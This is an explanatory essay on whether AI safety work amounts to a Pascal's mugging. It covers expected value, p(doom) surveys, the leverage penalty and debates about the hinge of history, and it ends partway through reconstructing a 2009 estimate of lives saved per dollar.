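# Is AI safety work a Pascal's mugging? Stakes, p(doom) and the chance of making a difference

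## What the objection says and which probability it is about

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it focuses on the worst case, in which AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. People in the field call the probability of that outcome p(doom). Critics sometimes dismiss the work as a Pascal's mugging, a case in which someone who maximises expected value seems to have to make an absurd sacrifice for a tiny probability of a vast but finite payoff. Defenders usually answer that p(doom) is not tiny. Whether that answer succeeds depends on which probability the objection is about.

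### Expected value, the wager and the mugging

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $3 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000. The buyer ends up $4,997 ahead with probability 0.001 and $3 behind with probability 0.999, so the expected value is $4.997 − $2.997, or $2. Someone who maximises expected value would buy the ticket, even though they would almost certainly lose $3.

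If the prize were a thousand times larger and the probability of winning a thousand times smaller, the expected value would still be $2. The rule has no minimum probability, so for any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make up for it.

Pascal's wager is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward; if not, the believer has given up something finite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so one should believe however unlikely God's existence may be. One objection is that expected-value arithmetic breaks down when rewards are infinite. Pascal's mugging avoids this objection because, as the explainer *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* puts it, it is a finite version of the wager, in which a mugger promises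 an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet. A bigger promise is less believable, but the reward can grow faster than its probability shrinks, so for a large enough promise, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Some people have seriously reasoned this way about the far future. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes their argument that if the long-term future affects septillions of sentient beings, then taking even a one in a sextillion chance of improving it looks like the most important thing anyone could do. (A septillion is 10<sup>24</sup> and a sextillion is 10<sup>21</sup>, so a one in a sextillion chance of helping a septillion beings amounts to helping a thousand in expectation.) The essay objects that people cannot think about probabilities this small. They can handle 1 in 100, and with practice 1 in 10,000, but around one in a billion they confuse themselves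 more than they learn.

### The objection and the usual reply

Applied to AI safety, the objection runs roughly as follows.

1. Work on AI safety has only a tiny probability of preventing a catastrophe.
2. The case for doing the work anyway multiplies that tiny probability by a vast stake.
3. If the case for a serious sacrifice multiplies a tiny probability by a vast stake, one should refuse the sacrifice, as one should refuse the mugger.
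4. So one should refuse to give up money or a career for AI safety on the strength of that case.

Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, a short wiki entry, gives what it considers the standard reply, which is that "very small" can describe very different probabilities. Some people call 1% very small, whereas the mugger's probability is one divided by a number too long to write out. According to this reply, ordinary expected value calculations work for probabilities like 1%, and the chance of reducing the risk through AI safety work is closer to 1% than to the mugger's odds.

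In conversation, people often give a shorter reply, that p(doom) is high and so AI safety work is not a Pascal's mugging. This differs from the wiki's version, whose last step concerns what the work can achieve, the subject of premise 1. The short reply concerns how likely the catastrophe is, and premise 1 is not about that. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that whether something is a mugging depends on the probability that you make a difference, so the short reply needs a further premise connecting p(doom) to that probability. Thornley doesn't endorse the objection either, and thinks premise 1 is false for many individuals.

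### Stake, p(doom) and the chance of averting doom

It helps to pull three quantities apart. The *stake* is the difference in value between the good and the bad outcome. In a human extinction it includes the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and on some views a great many future lives as well. *p(doom)* is the baseline risk, before the action under discussion. The *chance of averting doom* is the probability that a given action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This last quantity means nothing until one has said whose action it is, since a donor, a company, a state and the whole world have very different powers. It is a difference between two probabilities:

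chance of averting doom = p(doom without the action) − p(doom with the action)

The equation holds for actions that cannot themselves cause the catastrophe. If an action might cause it, the subtraction gives the action's *net effect on risk*, which is the chance that it averts doom minus the chance that it causes doom. If we set that case aside for now, the expected benefit of an action is the chance that it averts doom multiplied by the stake, and p(doom) affects the result only through the subtraction.

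Suppose that p(doom) is 50% and that a $1,000 donation to a safety organisation would lower it to 49.9999999%. The world is in terrible danger, but the donor's chance of averting it is one in a billion. The table compares this case with some others. All the numbers are invented.

| p(doom) without the action | p(doom) with the action | Chance of averting doom |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.9999999% | 1 in a billion |
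| 50% | 49% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 1 in a million |

In the bottom row the catastrophe is half a million times less likely than in the top row, but the action is a thousand times more likely to avert it.

p(doom) is still relevant, because an action cannot remove more risk than there is. That makes p(doom) a ceiling on the chance of averting doom, and the ceiling helps the critic more than the defender. A critic who showed that p(doom) is one in a trillion would have established premise 1 for every possible actor at once. A defender who shows that p(doom) is 50% has ruled out that particular route to premise 1, and no more.

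For $1,000, the donor in the top row gets a one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people. The expected value is eight lives, which is an excellent return, so the calculation favors donating even here. The critic can accept the arithmetic and still object that nobody should act on a calculation that multiplies such a tiny probability by such enormous stakes.

### What people think p(doom) is

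The estimates vary enormously, partly because different surveys ask different people about different catastrophes.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has produced some of the most careful recent forecasts. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey wave, in mid-2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow,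 the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

These figures are not quite estimates of p(doom), because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could leave the rest to recover, and AI could take permanent control of the world without killing anyone. But the panel includes people with no professional attachment to AI risk, and even the slow-progress figure for 2100 is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging.

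Surveys of AI researchers cover doom more directly. The figure that people still quote most often, 5%, is an old one from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. Wording made some difference, as one of the question's four variants had a median of 10% instead of 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

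AI Impacts has since published a further round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with answers from 2024. It is probably the source of the quartiles that the commentator Richard Hanania cites from a survey of December 2024. A quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, some as high as 100%. Hanania remarks in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that an outsider can usually defer to expert consensus, but that the experts don't have one here.

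The choice of respondents can matter more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event an adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. The paper gives the obvious explanation, that the audience was self-selected. It also lists the considerable advances in AI over the more than two years between the surveys, and a change to the question, which now included a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded".

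In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. Playtech.ro reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. These answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because "very plausible" doesn't correspond to a specific probability and "a major risk" need not mean extinction.

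*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert guesses that range from a confident 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, examined the cause of this disagreement and found that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. That may explain some of the low guesses, but it does not show that the high ones are right, since people who already worry about AI are the most likely to study those concepts.

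In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The journalist Amanda Shendruk replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that such numbers have no data behind them and lend false authority to a wild claim. (Her article changed the time limit from "within the next decade" to "by 2030".) Her complaint about data is fair, but it differs from the mugging objection. A lack of solid support for 10% would also leave an estimate of one in a billion unsupported, so a critic who wants premise 1 still has to argue for a tiny number.

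### Why a survey of p(doom) cannot settle the matter

All of these surveys and forecasts measure baseline risk. None of them measures anyone's power to change it.

One recent study comes closer, because it compares risk with and without an action. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks under two scenarios in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. MIT Sloan reports that they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe on current trajectories, but only five with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective interventions. However, the action is a whole society's, and a "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, which is far short of doom. Counting risks above a threshold also hides how much each one changes, since a drop from 11% to 9% counts the same as a drop from 60% to 2%.

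Someone who forecasts p(doom) also has to guess what everybody else will do about the danger, and that guess becomes part of the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that some forecasters in LEAP's ninth wave expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A reader's comment under Hanania's article makes a similar point about optimists who are counting on regulation. This baseline is right for a single donor, because other people will act whether or not the donor gives. For the world as a whole, the comparison should be with a future in which nobody does anything, and a forecast that already counts on a response will understate the risk in that future. The word "unimpeded" in the Harvard question was presumably meant to specify this second baseline.

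Asking experts for p(doom) twice, once with a particular donation and once without, would not show the donation's effect. Their answers are uncertain by whole percentage points at least, which is far too imprecise to detect a difference of one in a billion. Estimating one person's effect on the risk requires another method, such as asking how much of the risk the entire field could remove and what share of that reduction one more person would contribute.

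## The mugger who raises the offer

A one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people involves small numbers compared with the original case. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) was about how an AI should reason and did not discuss charity. Yudkowsky asked whether absurd possibilities would dominate the decisions of a machine that weighs every possibility by its probability.

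### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, they will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that they control a far bigger computer outside it.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The stranger's number has four arrows, and no physical comparison conveys its size.

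The stranger is almost certainly lying, but calculating an expected value requires a number for how likely the offer is to be real. A prior probability is the probability given to a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. Solomonoff induction, a well-known way of setting priors, formalizes Occam's razor by giving simpler hypotheses higher priors. The prior depends on the length of the computer program needed to describe the hypothesis, and it halves with every extra bit. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits gets a prior of about one in a million.

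That sounds strict, and it is strict enough for moderately huge numbers. Yudkowsky's later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), discusses a mugger who offers to save a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) lives. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior of about 10<sup>−100</sup>. A proper description of the mugger's story would have to specify the laws of the outer universe and the state of mind of somebody who lives there and wants five dollars, which could easily take more than 332 bits. The expected number of lives saved would then be below one.

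Suppose the mugger now offers a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To cancel that stake, the story would have to take about a googol bits to describe, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a very short program can compute a googolplex, so the new story takes hardly more bits than the old one. Its prior therefore barely falls, while the stake grows enormously.

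Someone who maximises expected value therefore pays the mugger. A more serious problem is that, for any action, one can think of a far-fetched hypothesis on which it affects 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and then an even more far-fetched one on which it affects more. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum doesn't converge, and expected value can't be used to choose between actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person would laugh the mugger off, whereas an AI built to follow this arithmetic would pay. He would not have paid either, but he admitted that he could not say what was wrong with the calculation.

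### A wallet for 1,000 quadrillion happy days

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal refuses because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100, and doubts that he has that much money.

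The mugger then changes the currency. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal, who values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>). The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also keep any promise he makes that night, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so an offer of 10 quadrillion days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

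expected gain = (1,000 quadrillion × 1 in 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky thinks these numbers are too small to cause trouble. The offer is 10<sup>18</sup> days, and he would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of having such powers. He is right about the figures, but Bostrom's mugger has a second trick that does not depend on them. Pascal has to name a probability that covers any promise, and only then does the mugger choose what to promise. If Pascal had said one in 10<sup>30</sup>, the mugger would have offered 10<sup>32</sup> days. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, compare this to a game in which the higher number wins and the second player hears the first player's number before choosing.

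Pascal had already answered this trick when the mugger was offering livres, by arguing that a larger sum was less likely to arrive. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects to this. Pascal could have said the same about happy days. He should have waited to hear the promise before asking how probable it was.

### Why a larger promise can be less credible

It isn't obvious that Pascal would have been justified in giving a larger offer a lower probability, since a man with magical powers might find a quadrillion days as easy to grant as one. But there are ordinary reasons to doubt larger offers more. The first is that the mugger chooses the number, and a liar can promise a large amount as easily as a small one, while fewer people can keep the larger promise. Suppose a million strangers each promise Pascal 100 livres, and 1,000 of them would pay. His expected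 return from each promise is 0.1 livres. If they all promise 20,000 livres instead, and only two of them have that much and would hand it over, his expected return drops to 0.04 livres.

The mugger also has a motive to exaggerate, at least when he is talking to someone who multiplies the payoff by its probability. Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the request itself is evidence against his story, because a man without powers has more use for a wallet than a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days. By Bayes' theorem, which says how evidence should change a probability, hearing the request should make Pascal less confident that the mugger has powers. This is a good reason to lower the probability, but only by a fixed factor. Even if the factor is a trillion, the mugger can use arrow notation to name a payoff large enough to outweigh it.

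And anybody could say the same thing. *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), a reply to Yudkowsky's second essay, observes that muggers carry guns because people hand money to muggers with guns, and that they would point bananas instead if people paid for that. Paying whoever names the biggest number would attract people who name big numbers, so the essay recommends that we give no extra credit for a number whose only support is that someone said it. But when we can check the numbers, saving 20,000 birds should matter much more to us than saving 2,000.

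One reader of the essay objected that these costs all fall in the ordinary world, and that a lifetime of being swindled is trivial if there is even a one in a trillion chance that a googolplex of lives is at stake. The objection is correct on expected value. The banana argument gives a good policy for dealing with strangers, but it doesn't give refusing the mugger the higher expected value unless the probability is already extremely low.

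None of this makes an event improbable just because it is large. In the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, one commenter would worry about a threat to kill one person, worry less about a threat to kill a thousand, and ignore a threat to kill a million. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not skip the calculation on the grounds that so many deaths must be unlikely. In that case, nobody had chosen the number of deaths to make the threat more persuasive, as a mugger might.

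### The leverage penalty

Two days after the post appeared, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment that situations in which many people get hurt should have a "low correlation" with what a random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky at first took this for an arbitrary rule against big numbers, but then he saw the reason for it. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, at most a few of them can have sole control over the lives of all the others. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore think it extremely unlikely that they are one of those few.

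Yudkowsky later named this the leverage penalty. In its simplest form, the prior probability that you are in a position to decide the fate of *N* people is about 1/*N*. Evidence then raises the probability. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times more likely you would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. As long as *L* is much smaller than *N*, the probability after the evidence is about *L*/*N*, and

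expected lives saved ≈ *N* × (*L*/*N*) = *L*

*N* has dropped out. Here is what happens if the evidence favours the claim by 1,000 to 1:

| People the claim says you can save | Prior probability | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | about 1 in 8 million | about 1,000 |
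| a googolplex | 1 in a googolplex | about 1,000 in a googolplex | about 1,000 |

The mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. If he wants Pascal to take him more seriously, he has to produce better evidence.

Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares this rule with the alternatives. If the probability shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always get the wallet by promising enough. If it shrinks at the same rate or faster, a mugger who fails with a small offer can't succeed by enlarging it. Gwern prefers the same rate, because a faster one makes the answer depend on how a deal is divided. An agent with a faster-shrinking prior might refuse one deal for $20 yet accept 2,000 deals for a penny each that add up to the same deal.

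The rule can look like an excuse for not handing over the money. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal tries a similar formula, in which the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is always below one in *x* million. The mugger then says that 2<sup>*x*</sup> colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected value infinite. Pascal changes the formula so that the probability falls faster, and the mugger fairly asks what reason he has for this, apart from wanting to keep his money. Hanson's argument gives a reason, because in any population few members can control all the rest.

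However, the argument works by counting people who might have been you, and the mugger can threaten something else. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* proposed a factory farm with even more pigs than there were people in the mugger's original threat. You already know that you are not a pig, so it is harder to argue that you should have expected to be one of the victims. Bostrom's mugger raises a similar difficulty because he offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so *N* is one. Restoring the penalty would require counting days of life instead of people, and asking how likely Pascal was to find himself on the one day that decides all the others.

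The penalty also has a problem with cheap offers. With no evidence either way, *L* is 1, and the penalty reduces the mugger's offer to one life for five dollars, which is still a bargain. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives and leaves happy. Yudkowsky's remedy is to apply the complexity penalty as well, so that an elaborate story starts with a probability well below 1/*N*. The sum over all possible stories also needs this second penalty to converge.

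### Could any evidence be enough?

The leverage penalty invites the opposite complaint, that it makes people too hard to convince. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and his victim puts the chance that he can do it at one in a googolplex. The victim still refuses after the mugger's clothes turn into robes full of galaxies and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. To overcome a prior that low, he would need around a googol bits of evidence, more than any human being can take in. He would always find it more likely that a chance rearrangement of his neurons had made him hallucinate the scene.

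A few days later a colleague brings him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects them too. If they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and people alive today could affect whether those descendants ever existed. His prior rules that out, so he concludes that the physics must be wrong.

Yudkowsky found that the penalty need not lead to such stubborn behaviour. Suppose the burning sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. By the formula above, paying him now saves a billion lives in expectation, so the victim should pay at once, although he still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this as well. He would prefer to react to a hole in the sky by suspecting that his tiny prior had been a mistake. But he adds that the mugger has to open the sky for real,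 and cannot collect the money by asking his victim to imagine it. He called the problem wide open, and said he knew of nothing better than the two penalties together. (Other solutions leave the probabilities alone and change the decision rule, by capping the value of outcomes or by ignoring small probabilities.)

The difficulty disappears for stakes that fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes very loosely that the galaxies within our reach could support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. About 10<sup>11</sup> humans have ever lived, each for a century at most. If the whole future depends on these early humans, their position is rare, and he puts the prior probability of being in it at around 10<sup>−68</sup>.

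That looks hopeless, but one bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 226 doublings are enough to overcome a prior of 10<sup>−68</sup>. People take in that much evidence all the time. If you toss a coin 226 times and write down the results, you will have good reason to believe in a sequence that had a probability of about 10<sup>−68</sup> beforehand. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, you can look around the room and see that you are a human being on Earth in the early days of technology, because hardly any of the inhabitants of a galactic future would see anything like it. (If that future contained many simulations of our time, the view from your room would be weaker evidence, and your expected influence would be smaller.)

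He extends the argument to people who give to charities that try to prevent human extinction. If about 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, they are one in ten million of all the humans who have ever lived. Establishing that you are one of them takes only about 23 more bits of evidence, and he thinks the experience of clicking on the donation page can supply them. But the click shows only that you have donated to a project, not that the project will save anybody. A donor to a useless charity would see the same page. The 226 bits establish that you live at a time when a great deal might be at stake, but they don't establish your own chance of averting doom.

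### Do we live at an unusually influential time?

In *Are we living at the hinge of history*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) doubts even the part about when we live. He measures people's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it for later. He then considers the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that will have an astronomical population.

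He sets his prior by treating you as a random member of the whole population. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about as likely as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

MacAskill accepts that evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10<sup>−68</sup>, the same as Yudkowsky's figure, yet we believe in the order we see when we deal the cards. But if they came out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, we would conclude that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", meaning improbable on the usual assumption but quite likely on some other plausible one. He thinks the belief that we live at the most important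 time in history is fishy in this sense, because bad reasoning would easily produce it. Events around us are more vivid than those in the distant past or future, and people who want the world to do more about extinction, among whom he includes himself, have a reason to overstate the case.

He then argues that raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by about ten million to one. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance favours its hypothesis by about three to one. When he wrote, the arguments that AI will decide the future were informal and few outside critics had examined them in depth, and he saw no reason to give them millions of times the weight of a decent trial.

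Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from the one people usually make. In MacAskill's version, an astronomical number of people will live after us, which guarantees that humanity survives. But those who think our time is special usually think so because humanity might not survive it. They need only claim that the expected number of future people is astronomical.

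This changes the prior enormously. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, we should average 1/*N* over the possibilities, which is not the same as dividing 1 by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people follow.

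- One divided by the average of *N* is about 10<sup>−18</sup>, or MacAskill's one in a million trillion.
- The average of 1/*N* is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000.

The second figure is the right one, and it is larger by thirteen orders of magnitude. Evidence of fairly ordinary strength could overcome it.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, and p(doom) matters to his reply. The more likely we are to be the last generation, the less surprising it is that we should be among the most influential people from now on. But that is only because we would have few rivals for influence if nobody came after us. It does not show that anyone could have prevented the extinction. MacAskill makes the same point about the view that we live in a time of perils. He thinks it would be merely of historical interest if we could do nothing about the danger.

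His conclusion is also milder than the mugging objection. He thinks that people who want to do the most good over the long run should generally invest their money for a more influential time, since at a 5% real return it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. This is a good argument against spending now if both the money and someone to spend it will still be around in 200 years. It is much weaker against a risk of extinction in the next few decades, because an investment can't help future people if extinction prevents them from existing.

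### A pint to save humanity

The muggers so far invented both their powers and their victims. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger bases the stakes on published research. He approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He has brought papers estimating that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, that allows for ten quadrillion future lives.

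The rest of the story is less scholarly. A secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the beer also runs a vaccine laboratory, which is £2 short on its electricity bill, and the price of one more pint would keep the lights on until the vaccine was ready. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint would then make the difference at one in a million:

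1 in a billion × 1 in a million = 1 in a quadrillion

1 in a quadrillion × 10 quadrillion lives = 10 expected lives

Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out from some other cause before the billion years are over. He puts the chance at 99%, so they agree to divide the benefit by a hundred. That leaves a tenth of a life, which is still a lot for £2, so he buys the pint.

The leverage penalty does not give Pascal a reason to refuse. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, it gives a prior of one in ten quadrillion, which is only ten times lower than his own figure, and saving one expected life for £2 would still be excellent value. He should worry more about the link between the pint and the plague. He could and did look up the habitability of the Earth, but for the secret organisation, the vaccine and the unpaid bill he has only the word of the mugger, who wants a drink. The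 figure of one in a million had no particular basis. There was just as much basis for one in a trillion, which would have made the pint worth a ten-millionth of a life after the discount.

The mugger also warns that Pascal will now have to consider extinction whenever he does anything. If he drives to one of two grocery shops, for example, he will pass an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal answers that he can tell an equally silly story about the other shop. Its bright orange packaging might irritate some future leader into a rash decision, while the first shop's is a soothing blue. He proposes to treat the stories as cancelling out and shop wherever he likes. The mugger replies that two stories can both be possible without being equally probable, and that with so much at stake the smallest difference in probability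 decides the matter.

People have long disputed whether stories like these cancel. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, several readers argued that the mugger might just as well kill all those people *because* you paid him. Yudkowsky answered that the two probabilities might be close but had no reason to be exactly equal. The mugger said he would kill them if you didn't pay, not if you did, and his saying so is at least slight evidence. When the stake is 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, any difference in probability large enough to write out in decimals outweighs everything else.

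Hiller and Hasan defend the cancelling by arguing that the mugger draws attention to one remote possibility and leaves out countless others. Perhaps another visitor from the Seventh Dimension rewards people who refuse to hand over their wallets. Pascal has to decide from his own point of view, and as far as he can tell, these unmentioned possibilities are worth as much in total if he hands over his wallet as if he refuses. Hiller and Hasan suspect that at least some of Balfour's everyday risks cancel in the same way.

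The defence is stronger in the case of the shops because the stake is smaller. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the two sides need only match closely, whereas with 3↑↑↑↑3 they would have to match exactly. If one shop were more dangerous than the other by one part in 10<sup>25</sup>, the difference would be worth a billionth of a life, or less than two seconds. Pascal can't prove that the difference is so small, but he has no evidence that it is larger or about which shop is safer, so it seems reasonable to choose by the price of the groceries.

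Possible good and bad effects don't cancel out when there is evidence that one is more likely than the other. Hiller and Hasan give the example of driving a car, which might by some fluke improve the climate but is more likely to make it worse. Even a tiny effect of that kind counts, however many unlikely ways one can imagine of driving doing the opposite. Some AI safety work may likewise raise the risk, which is a reason to estimate the work's net effect on risk but doesn't show that the harms and benefits are equal.

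### When a large stake is evidence against a claim

A large stake is a reason to doubt a claim if the claimant could choose its size and gains by making it larger, and if the claim would sound much the same if it were false. It is also a reason for doubt if the claim puts you in a position that very few of the people affected could share, unless you have evidence that you are in that position. All of this applies to the mugger's claim, but only some of it applies to arguments about AI risk.

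An extinction would kill about eight billion people now alive, and a fundraiser can't raise that figure. A fundraiser has much more freedom in choosing a number of future lives. Balfour's mugger counts ten quadrillion of them, MacAskill mentions a trillion trillion, and Yudkowsky's very loose guess for the reachable universe is 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. If a case for giving to AI safety works with the last of these numbers but fails with eight billion, it is open to the same suspicion as the mugger's offer. A wary donor can leave out future lives and see whether the donation still looks worthwhile.

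Some people who argue that AI is dangerous have a motive to exaggerate, because they raise money for work on the problem or have built careers on it. This is a good reason to discount their estimates of p(doom) and to look at forecasts from people with less to gain, such as the economists and superforecasters in the LEAP panel. It is an even better reason to be careful with estimates of what a donation would achieve, because outsiders rarely make them and the only one available often comes from the organisation asking for the money.

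Anyone can claim that AI will kill us all, just as anyone can claim to be from the Seventh Dimension, but people who distrust the speaker can examine an argument about AI for themselves. Like the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, it concerns how something in the world works. MacAskill's complaint that the arguments were informal and little examined was a fair reason to give them less weight in 2020. Further research can answer that complaint, which isn't true of doubts about what the mugger can do in the Seventh Dimension.

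The leverage penalty matters least. When eight billion lives are at stake, it gives a prior of one in eight billion. The $1,000 donor with a one in a billion chance of averting doom is claiming only eight times that, which modest evidence could support. Someone who claims a 1 in 100 chance needs evidence that favours the claim by about 80 million to one, or about 26 bits. That claim would be preposterous from a random passer-by, but the head of a leading AI company could provide most of the evidence by showing that they hold that job.

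In the pub, the pint was a swindle even though the papers about the Earth's future were sound. Likewise, a donor to AI safety can accept the stakes and a high p(doom) and still need evidence that the money will change anything. That evidence can be poor even if nobody is lying, because an honest but rough guess at a donation's effect can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

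## The estimate of eight lives saved per dollar

In a 2009 talk at the Singularity Summit in New York, Anna Salamon made a guess of this kind: research on AI risk saves about eight lives per dollar in expectation. She was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists the talk as "How much it matters to know what matters".

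Two years later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take rough estimates like this at face value. This started the first serious dispute over whether a real AI safety charity depended on a Pascal's mugging.

### Rebuilding the calculation

Salamon multiplied four probabilities. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the same probabilities in its own calculation.

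| Event | Salamon's probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds advanced AI before humanity dies out in another way | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% |
| Humanity manages to build the safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.077, which the talk gave as 7%. With seven billion people alive, a 7% chance of saving everyone is worth 490 million lives. Salamon then divided by the cost. A commenter under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quotes a transcript of the talk: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." At that rate, 490 million lives cost about $60 million, which must be roughly what she thought the work would cost.

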